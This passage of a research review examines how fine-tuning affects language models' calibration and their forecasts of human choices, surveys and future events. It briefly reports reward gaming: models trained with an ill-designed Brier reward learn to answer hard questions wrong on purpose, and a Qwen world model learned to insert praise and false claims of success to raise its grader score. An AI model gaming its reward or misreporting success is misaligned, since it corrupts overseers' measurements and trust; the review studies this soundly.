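Base models still lead without the filters, winning 380 of 480 comparisons, or 79% instead of 91%. The reported p-value, below $10^{-40}$, overstates the certainty, because all the models predict the same decisions and 32 of the pairs belong to the Qwen family. Base models also won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is more convincing evidence.

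The drops were often large. In bargaining, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.39 to −0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B. Individual choices are hard to predict, so the base models' correlations of about 0.4 are not as low as they may seem. If half of all offers had a 30% chance of acceptance and the other half 70%, a model that predicted these chances exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.4.

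In the main comparison, the base models read plain text and the post-trained models read a chat format, so the format might have caused the difference. When both models in a pair read plain text, the base models won 5.0 times as often. When both read the post-trained model's chat format, which was new to the base models, the base models won 5.3 times as often. These ratios are lower than the original 9.7, so the format may contribute, but it can't explain most of the lead. The wording of the prompt can't explain most of it either. Across ten wordings tested on bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One wording was an explicit request to predict what a participant decided, and with it the base models won 105 to 3.

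### One-shot games and lotteries

The result reverses when people make a single decision with no history. Shapira and colleagues used about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons (4.1 to 1) and were ahead in all 12 types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons (2.2 to 1) on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

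The same reversal appears within the repeated games. Post-trained models won more comparisons in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, then fell far behind from the second round on. Only the first-round lead in bargaining is clear, since chance could easily produce leads as small as those in the other two games. The matrix games have no first-round result because all players of a game start from the same position, so there is nothing to correlate.

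Shapira and colleagues argue that both results come from a normative bias, in which fine-tuning shifts a model's predictions toward how people should act. This helps when people mostly do act that way, as in simple one-shot choices, but hurts once players start to bluff, retaliate and build reputations. As evidence, they compare choices and predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, the correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

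However, this explanation combines two norms that can conflict. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is betrayal, but most raters would probably approve of cooperation. The proposed cause of the bias is that raters reward cooperative and fair replies, yet the measured shift is toward the equilibrium. The correlations can't show whether post-trained models also expect too much cooperation, because a model that overestimated it by 20 points in every round would have the same correlation as one that didn't. Comparing the average predicted rate of cooperation with the real rate would show whether they do.

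### Other explanations for the reversal

Shapira and colleagues reject the explanation that fine-tuning makes models worse at predicting people in general, because post-trained models predict better than base models on one-shot games and lotteries.

Another possible explanation is sharpening, where predictions are pushed toward 0% or 100%. Sharpening would usually weaken a positive correlation, but it would not normally turn 0.39 into −0.27. It also doesn't obviously explain why the post-trained models do better in the first round.

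It is harder to rule out that fine-tuning made models worse at a more specific skill, using the record of the game to learn about a particular player, who may be patient, suspicious or angry. A good forecaster needs this skill from the second round on, so models that were worse at it would predict worse than base models only in later rounds, whether or not they had a normative bias. Base models are trained entirely to continue long documents written by people, so they may be better at picking up a player's habits. One of the prompts removed the dialogue from the record, which might have helped to test this, but too few pairs passed the filters.

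Researchers could separate the two explanations by selecting games in which the player has so far done exactly what game theory recommends. If the problem is a normative bias, post-trained models should predict the next move well. If the problem is poor use of the player's earlier moves, they should still predict less accurately than base models that use those moves to detect the player's consistency.

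The one-shot results also come from different people, and the researchers compared each prediction with the share of people who made a given choice, rather than with one person's decision as in the repeated games. One-shot games are common in textbooks, and fine-tuning may strengthen the textbook answer. The first-round results avoid these differences, but they are weaker.

### Survey answers

Opinion surveys gave an early sign that fine-tuning can make models less representative of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer letter with the share of people who gave that answer.

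Survey answers usually have an order, such as "a great deal," "a fair amount," "not too much" and "not at all." The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how many steps. If everyone answers "a great deal," a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away. They converted the distance into an agreement score, where 1 is a perfect match.

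OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 to 0.79 with every political group from very conservative to very liberal. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, and its score was 0.11 lower with very conservative people, 0.09 lower with moderates and 0.05 lower with liberals. Its answers therefore matched every group less well, but moved relatively closer to liberals. They were also too uniform, with more than 99% of the probability on approving of Joe Biden. No group of any size agrees that strongly, so the answer exaggerates a majority view as well as favoring one side. The companies had published little about how they built these models, so the two may differ in more than their fine-tuning.

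*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The prompt named a group, such as people living in the South, and the model had to predict how that group answered. On Pew questions, the average distance from the real answers was 0.173 for the base model and 0.308 for the chat model. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.178, so the base model was hardly better than guessing. The chat model was much worse, largely because sharpening had put a high probability on a single letter such as A.

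### Consensus and disagreement

Sharpening hurts predictions only when people disagree. The table takes questions with two possible answers and gives the error in percentage points for two simple forecasters:

| How people answer | Always predicts 50/50 | Always certain of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 10 | 40 |
| 75/25 | 25 | 25 |
| 95/5 | 45 | 5 |

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found this pattern in real models. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, including surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and risky choices. With $P$ for people's answers, $Q$ for the model's prediction and $U$ for equal probabilities, the score is

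$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect forecast scores 100, and equal probabilities score 0. In practice, the researchers average the denominator over each dataset, so that a question with evenly split answers doesn't cause a division by zero.

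Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score once the entropy of people's answers passed about 80% of its maximum, which is roughly a 75/25 split when there are two answers. The simple forecasters also score equally at that split, although this is partly a coincidence, since real base models don't always predict 50/50. Hu and colleagues estimate that lower entropy in the tuned models' predictions reduced their scores by 1.7 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction following, raised them by 6.5.

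Tuned models therefore did better overall on SimBench, at least above about 10 billion parameters, which seems to contradict the result for Llama 2. But Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters and asked the tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. They found written percentages worked much better than letter probabilities for tuned models. The comparison changes both the model and the measurement method, so it can't show how tuning affects either kind of output on its own.

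The difference between the two methods makes sense if fine-tuning turns the probability of a reply from a forecast into a choice. A model that always chooses the letter A may still be able to write that 60% of people would choose it. Shapira and colleagues took the game results only from token probabilities and never asked the models for a percentage, so the post-trained models might have given better forecasts in that form.

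Even with written percentages, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. On questions about manipulating others, believing in conspiracies or finding jokes funny, the five best models often predicted people's answers worse than assigning equal probability to every answer would. A normative bias could explain the results for manipulation, since a model that describes people as they ought to be would underestimate how many admit to manipulating others. It explains the results for jokes less well, because there is no obvious norm about what is funny.

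### Expecting people to be rational

A model's predictions can also be wrong because they overestimate how rational people's choices are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five post-trained models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. The rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value.

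People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose. When it answered immediately, its predictions correlated 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with what people chose. Reasoning improved the predictions somewhat but made them far more rational than people's actual choices.

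Reasoning also made the predictions all-or-nothing. In a sample of 1,000 problems, the models gave the same prediction every time they reasoned about a problem, even though people were often split. For three of the four models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning increased the squared error, although it also increased the correlation with people's choices.

These results are compatible with post-trained models doing better on lotteries. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, it sometimes ignored the probabilities entirely, which people don't do. A model with this problem can predict people better by moving toward the rational answer, even if its predictions end up more rational than people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people chose.

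People make a similar mistake about one another. In another experiment, the models judged how strongly each of 47 choices showed that a person liked a certain candy. Psychologists had found that people judge such choices as if others were almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o's judgments correlated with people's at 0.97. It may therefore have learned how people expect others to act, which differs from both how people act and how they should act. Liu and colleagues suggest that raters in RLHF reward replies that match their expectations, while replies that people write for supervised fine-tuning reflect how people behave. Their study included no base models, so this remains a hypothesis.

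As models become more capable, their judgments can also move further from people's. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. About 20 people per game estimated how likely each side was to win before playing it themselves. The researchers gave several models the same instructions and, for 78 of the games, could also calculate the result of perfect play.

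| | Share of variation in the results of perfect play that the estimates explain ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer to both perfect play and people's judgments. GPT-5 came even closer to perfect play but moved further from people's judgments. One would expect this once a model becomes better than people at the task, since a descriptive forecast has to predict people's mistakes too.

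The models were asked to judge the games themselves, not to predict people's judgments, so GPT-5's answers are not necessarily failed predictions. A model could know the right answer and still know what a beginner would say. But Collins and colleagues also found it hard to get GPT-5 to imitate a beginner, while they could get o3 closer to perfect play. The models differ in much more than preference fine-tuning, so the cause of the shift is unclear.

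Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like, not more rational, answers to questions about preferences, though the most advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. These were the models' own answers, not predictions of what people would say.

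### Training on what people choose

If fine-tuning in general damaged a model's forecasts of people, further training on human data should do so too. Suh and colleagues trained both versions of Llama 2 7B on the answers of 22 groups of Americans to 3,229 other survey questions. The training score was the KL divergence between the group's answers and the model's prediction, which rewards the model for matching the whole distribution. They then tested the models on Pew questions and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Lower numbers are better:

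| Version of Llama 2 7B | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

The chat model almost caught up on the Pew questions but stayed behind on the other survey. Most of its loss was therefore reversible, at least in this pair of models. A random resample of the real respondents was about 0.03 away from them on both surveys, and neither version of the model came close to that distance.

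In another test, they changed only the training target. They trained the base model on the same questions but gave it only the most popular answer in each group. Its distance on the Pew questions was then 0.163, only slightly better than before training. When they instead gave it many copies of each question, with answers in the same proportions as people's, the distance was 0.107. The model could learn to forecast disagreement from ordinary text prediction, but not from examples that treated one answer as correct. This training did not use human approval, so a model can fail to represent disagreement just because its training rewards a single best answer.

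Centaur is a larger example of training on human behavior. Binz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama models on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues used SimBench to compare it with a general instruction-tuned version of the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Both tuned models scored higher than the base model. The instruction-tuned model scored 16.6, mostly by doing well on questions where people agree, while Centaur scored 8.5 but kept more of the base model's ability to predict disagreement.

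Whether fine-tuning causes this loss therefore depends on what the training rewards. But Centaur's lower score shows that keeping a base model's range of predictions is not enough. SimBench questions differ from the experiments in Centaur's training data, and a model has to understand an unfamiliar task before it can predict how people will respond. Hu and colleagues think better simulators will need to combine the two kinds of tuning, which neither of these models did.

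## Attempts to restore or separate the belief

Researchers can test how badly fine-tuning has damaged a model's forecasts by trying to repair them. If a small repair works, the information was probably still in the network but no longer reached the output. The retraining test by Sorensen and colleagues suggests this for human-written text, as does temperature scaling for some exam questions. But a repair can also teach a model something new, so it is better evidence that the information survived if it takes little training and also improves forecasts on other kinds of questions.

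### Fine-tuning on known answers

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfident exam answers to the exaggerated preferences a model learns for some replies over others. Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, starts from the finished model because outsiders often can't get the earlier versions. They train the model for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three exams to lower the surprisal of the correct letter.

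This training mainly corrects confident mistakes. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 97%, the surprisal is 0.04 bits, and there is little to improve. If it gives a wrong letter 97% and the correct one 1%, the surprisal is 6.6 bits. The results below are for 2,000 other questions from the same exams.

| Model | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
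|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 | 2.4 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 3.8 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 5.4 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 6.5 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, so the models can't have learned many new answers. Most of the information needed for calibration must already have been in them. The repair also left the preferred style of reply largely intact. GPT-4 compared each repaired model's replies with the original's and chose the repaired model's between 46% and 62% of the time.

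Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less consistent. On a fourth exam, the Olmo model had an ECE of 2.3 points after fine-tuning and 11.6 after temperature scaling, but the two methods were about equal for Llama, and temperature scaling was better for Vicuna. Temperature scaling was also better for all four models on the original exams when Xiao and colleagues counted the probabilities of all the letters instead of just the chosen one.

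A second version of the method, which aims for higher accuracy, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds an explicit calibration target. The algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model's confidence toward that accuracy. It then repeats these steps with the updated model. Llama's accuracy rose to 83.4%, with an ECE of 9.0 points. But this version was no more accurate than the simpler one on the fourth exam, so the extra gain seems specific to the three training exams.

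Xiao and colleagues explain the higher error by a threshold, the accuracy of the best perfectly calibrated model. Any more accurate model must, by definition, be miscalibrated. But this limit applies only to the network's own output. A user could still replace each confidence with the measured accuracy of answers given with that confidence, without changing the answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

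Exam letters are a special case because the model's whole answer is one token. For longer answers, developers can ask the model to state its confidence and reward it with a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

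$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.41 |

A model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $q = p$, and the first is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. A model that chose the other answer, which has a 30% chance of being correct, and honestly stated 30% would average only 0.09.

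Damani and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, with questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. A copy trained only for correctness reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 37 points, which means it stated almost 100% confidence nearly every time. The copy trained with the combined reward reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 3 points.

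The reward accounts for most of this difference. Asking the first copy to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only to 34 points, while the second copy had an ECE of 9 points even without that analysis.

On six other sets of questions, the second copy's ECE was 21 points, compared with 46 for the first copy and 40 for the base model. Damani and colleagues also added up the second copy's confidences in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be correct. The totals were close to 100% on the type of question used in training but often higher on other types, so the stated confidences did not always form a consistent set of probabilities.

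*ConfTuner* (2025), a related method, uses the Brier score to directly train the probabilities that a model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100, without reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that make wrong answers profitable

A scoring rule alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. With only the Brier penalty, an honest model averages −0.21 on the answer with a 70% chance. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards, including on questions like those Damani and colleagues used:

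| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the average reward of an honest answer to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model then earns more reward by deliberately answering hard questions wrong, and accuracy fell most on those questions relative to its starting level. This reward drove accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but did almost no harm on another. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will learn to answer wrong on purpose.

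They also describe every reward of this kind that avoids the problem. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring quizzes so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above some confidence threshold. Someone with 70% confidence should answer when the threshold is below 70% and abstain otherwise. Averaging the scores over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence that avoids the problem, and adding a bonus for correct answers doesn't change this. Weighting each score in proportion to one minus its threshold produces exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

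A reward that is safe in this sense can still train a model badly. One such reward lowered accuracy on easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

### One distribution for belief and accuracy

In these experiments, the forecast is a number the model writes next to its answer. The probabilities of the answers themselves can also stay calibrated if the reward depends on them. *SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discuss such a reward for models that choose among fixed options. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave the answer it chose.

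Suppose the first of two answers is right 70% of the time:

| Model's probability for the first answer | Average reward for giving the first | Average reward for giving the second | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | −0.2 | The probability rises |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | No change on average |
| 90% | −0.2 | 0.2 | The probability falls |

If the true probability is 70%, a reward for correctness alone would push the model's probability to 100%. Subtracting the model's probability from the reward makes training follow the gradient of the Brier score instead, so the probability settles at 70%.

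*SanSi* compares this reward with ordinary supervised training in three pairs of runs. The ECE was 9.3, 7.1 and 6.4 points with the reward and 9.9, 10.0 and 7.9 without it, while accuracy differed by less than a point. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the correct answer is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. The reward is useful when developers learn only whether the chosen option was right, for example after sending a message to one department.

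So one distribution can serve as both belief and goal if the goal is accuracy. The model estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the software can then choose the most probable one. The goal requires no change to the estimates, because better estimates help achieve it.

This is no longer true if people care about something else. Suppose raters add a bonus of 0.5 for a reassuring diagnosis that has a 30% chance of being right. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, the model would receive an average of 0.59 for that diagnosis and 0.49 for the more likely one. It would give the reassuring diagnosis but still state 30%, so the preference would change its choice but not its forecast. If raters also like confident wording and add $0.4q$ to the reward, the stated confidence that maximizes the reward rises from 30% to 50%. A scoring rule ensures that stating the true probability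 is optimal only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated number.

Even when the goal is accuracy, training a model for calibration at the same time can be difficult. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that when an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers, the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Damani and colleagues prove that the same outputs are best for both. The proofs are compatible because the first concerns steps during training and the second concerns the optimum.

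Ma and colleagues keep the rewards for correctness and calibration separate within one network. The model reasons and answers, then states its confidence. The correctness reward updates the reasoning, and the calibration reward updates the confidence. The confidence target is based partly on the share of sampled answers to the same question that were right, which is less noisy than a single result. Across five mathematics tests, this method lowered the ECE of Qwen3 8B from 43.5 to 12.8 points and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues' reward gave 4.3% lower accuracy.

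### Training agents to predict consequences

An agent also needs beliefs about what its actions will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, trains language models to predict how computer environments such as terminals, websites and phones respond to an action. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model on single predictions, without letting it act, and then tested it as an agent.

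On a set of terminal tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The share of explicit predictions in its reasoning that came true also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an address before consulting the routing table, and so changed the right file. The untrained model predicted the opposite and ran out of time.

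The team concludes that better prediction caused the better performance. But each model chose what to predict, so the trained model may also have chosen easier things to predict. The reward was also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because most of it came from another language model's ratings. During development, the model learned to raise its score by inserting praise, such as a claim that an operation had succeeded. The team added automatic checks and stricter grading to limit this.

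In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested the causal claim by training copies of Qwen2.5 7B to predict what would happen next in a text-based household game. One copy learned from the true results, a second from real results of other actions, and a third received random rewards.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
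|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on mismatched results made much worse predictions than the untrained model but solved three times as many tasks with one attempt at each. In one case, it wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, and then used the microwave successfully. All the trained copies considered more alternative actions and spent less time repeating themselves, which may explain most of the improvement. When the agents no longer had a list of allowed actions, the copy trained on true results did worse than the other two.

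Correct predictions still seem to have helped a little when the list was available. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues, in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning. The audit used a smaller model and different tasks than the Qwen team did, so it doesn't refute their result. But the Qwen team didn't compare their training with mismatched or random training, and in the audit even random rewards raised prediction accuracy by 7 points.

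The copy trained on mismatched results is the most informative about the single-distribution idea. If an agent acted by making its predictions come true, damaging those predictions should also have damaged its actions. In this network, however, the written predictions and the choice of action were largely independent.

### Recovering many possible answers

Some forecasts must cover a range of possible answers. Sorensen and colleagues' spectrum tuning trains a model on sequences that begin with a description of, for example, a survey or a type of poem, followed by many examples in random order. The model learns to predict each example from the description and the examples before it.

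The first example could be anything that fits the description, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all the possibilities. For later examples, it has to adjust to the ones it has already seen, such as one person's previous survey answers. The training score is ordinary surprisal, and each model sees the data only once, which reduces the risk of overconfidence.

In a test with an international values survey, the models predicted individual people's answers. For Gemma 3 12B, the average surprisal was 1.50 nats for the base model, 4.10 for the instruction-tuned model and 1.36 after spectrum tuning. All three versions' most probable answers were right 40% to 43% of the time, so the instruction-tuned model's main problem was excessive confidence. Across three model families and five multiple-choice datasets, the spectrum-tuned model was the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons.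 Sorensen and colleagues also report that spectrum tuning often increases the number of different valid answers a model produces, even compared with the base model.

These spectrum-tuned models started from base models, so the method replaced the usual fine-tuning instead of repairing its effects. The resulting models are weaker general assistants. The results show that a model can keep a broad forecast through further training if the training rewards the whole distribution, but not that the same model could also have strong preferences about its replies.

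### Keeping two distributions

Developers can also leave the tuned model as it is and keep the base model for forecasts. They can then recover the reward from the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and show users the base model's forecast next to the tuned model's answer. This restores the original forecast exactly, but every question needs two models. The forecast can also become outdated. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the base model was right 39.7% of the time and the model trained for correctness 63.0%, so a calibrated forecast of the base model's success would be too pessimistic about the trained model's answers.

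Damani and colleagues tried a variant that avoids this problem by training a second copy of the base model to judge whether the first model's answers are correct. They also tried a probe, a simple linear formula that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the first model's internal state. The table compares these with the other sources of confidence. AUROC again measures ranking, and guessing scores 50%.

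| Source of confidence | ECE, training task (points) | AUROC, training task | ECE, other tasks (points) | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model trained for correctness | 37 | 50% | 46 | 50% |
| That model's token probabilities for its answer | 36 | 72% | 42 | 60% |
| Second model started from the base model | 7 | 66% | 24 | 58% |
| Linear probe | 10 | 55% | 38 | 53% |
| Stated by the model trained with the combined reward | 3 | 69% | 21 | 68% |

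The second model restored most of the calibration on the training task. On mathematics, it also separated right from wrong answers better than the model with the combined reward (78% against 67%). On other tasks, the combined reward gave better forecasts, perhaps because a model that solves the problem itself can use its own reasoning to judge the answer. Using a second model also requires training and running another large network.

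The probe needs much less computation, but its low ECE is misleading. Giving every answer a confidence of 63% would produce an ECE near zero on the training task, and the probe was little better than this at identifying wrong answers. The network may still have contained the information, since the probe applied only a linear formula to the last layer. Damani and colleagues cite work by Orgad and colleagues that found detailed signs of truthfulness inside language models.

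The token probabilities are better evidence of a hidden belief. They were far too high, but on the training task they separated right from wrong answers better than any other source, while the same model's stated confidence carried no information. Training for correctness had left a usable ranking in the network that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

For agents, the corresponding design uses one model to predict the world and another to act. The Qwen team used its largest world model to simulate an environment where a smaller agent could practice. On one set of everyday computer tasks, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, it rose only to 66.7, so the quality of the predictions mattered in this case. The drawback is that the simulator is much larger than the agent, with 397 billion parameters compared with 35 billion.

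A separate world model can also be made to describe a fictional world without giving the agent false beliefs about the real one. The team instructed the simulator to generate search results about fictional events and to leave full answers out of the previews, so that the agent would have to open the pages. After this training, the agent scored 50.3% on real search tasks, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine.

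## What released models show in use

Most controlled comparisons use small or older open models, because researchers need both the base and post-trained versions, and companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' reports on recent models also omit calibration results. Outsiders can still test how well the released models forecast real events, but without a matched base model, the results don't show whether preference fine-tuning made the forecasts worse.

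### Forecasting against professionals

The strictest forecasting tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so neither the training data nor a web search can contain the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments of this kind for AI programs, which it calls bots. One question in early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. On some questions, a team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots can't see.

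*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
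| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | – |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Even so, four professionals beat every individual bot that summer, compared with nine of the ten in the spring.

ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

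That comparison is weaker than the one on Metaculus, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment, and warns that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

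Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a contract is a forecast. Dominus points out in *The Copier Line* (2026) that ForecastBench gives forecasters this price. By August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had demonstrably beaten the price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by copying what traders believe. The Metaculus result is better evidence of a bot's own forecasting ability, because the bots had no access to the professionals' forecasts.

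### How much comes from the model

The leading bots consist of much more than one language model. The winner in spring 2026 ran several news searches and research programs in parallel before forecasting, then combined the results of several runs. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, the top five bots of this kind in late 2025 beat simple versions by 5 to 11 points per question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

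Search can greatly improve forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested their system on 64 live markets with and without search. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so without search the system must have been confidently wrong about many events. The effect was much smaller on ForecastBench, where agentic search improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114.

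Additional training might also explain some good results. ForecastBench allows fine-tuned entries, and some developers train models on past questions with known outcomes. For example, the company Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning and raised its score on old Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8. Such training can reward accurate forecasts directly, so it could restore an ability that earlier fine-tuning had weakened.

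The evidence on longer reasoning is less clear. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran bots with the same prompt and a news service, varying the model and its reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with high reasoning effort and 6.5 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. Both models scored higher with more reasoning, but the 95% intervals overlap widely.

### Forecasts without news

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested what six post-trained models could forecast from memory by giving them only the text of resolved prediction-market questions. On events after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. These beat the score of about 0.216 that would come from giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The larger of two older Qwen models roughly matched this baseline, and the smaller one did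 worse.

One can split a Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that are likely to happen from those that aren't. For Claude Opus, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty was $0.012 - 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193$. Calibration error is an average of squared gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. Opus's bigger problem was that it could barely tell which events would happen, which is understandable for a forecaster without access to news.

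About 480 of the roughly 1,150 later questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resolved before its training cutoff of January 2026, so some of these events were not new to it. It still did no better than the older Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that having data from that period didn't help much.

### Too confident or too cautious

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse calibration. Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi without search. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that more reasoning makes calibration worse.

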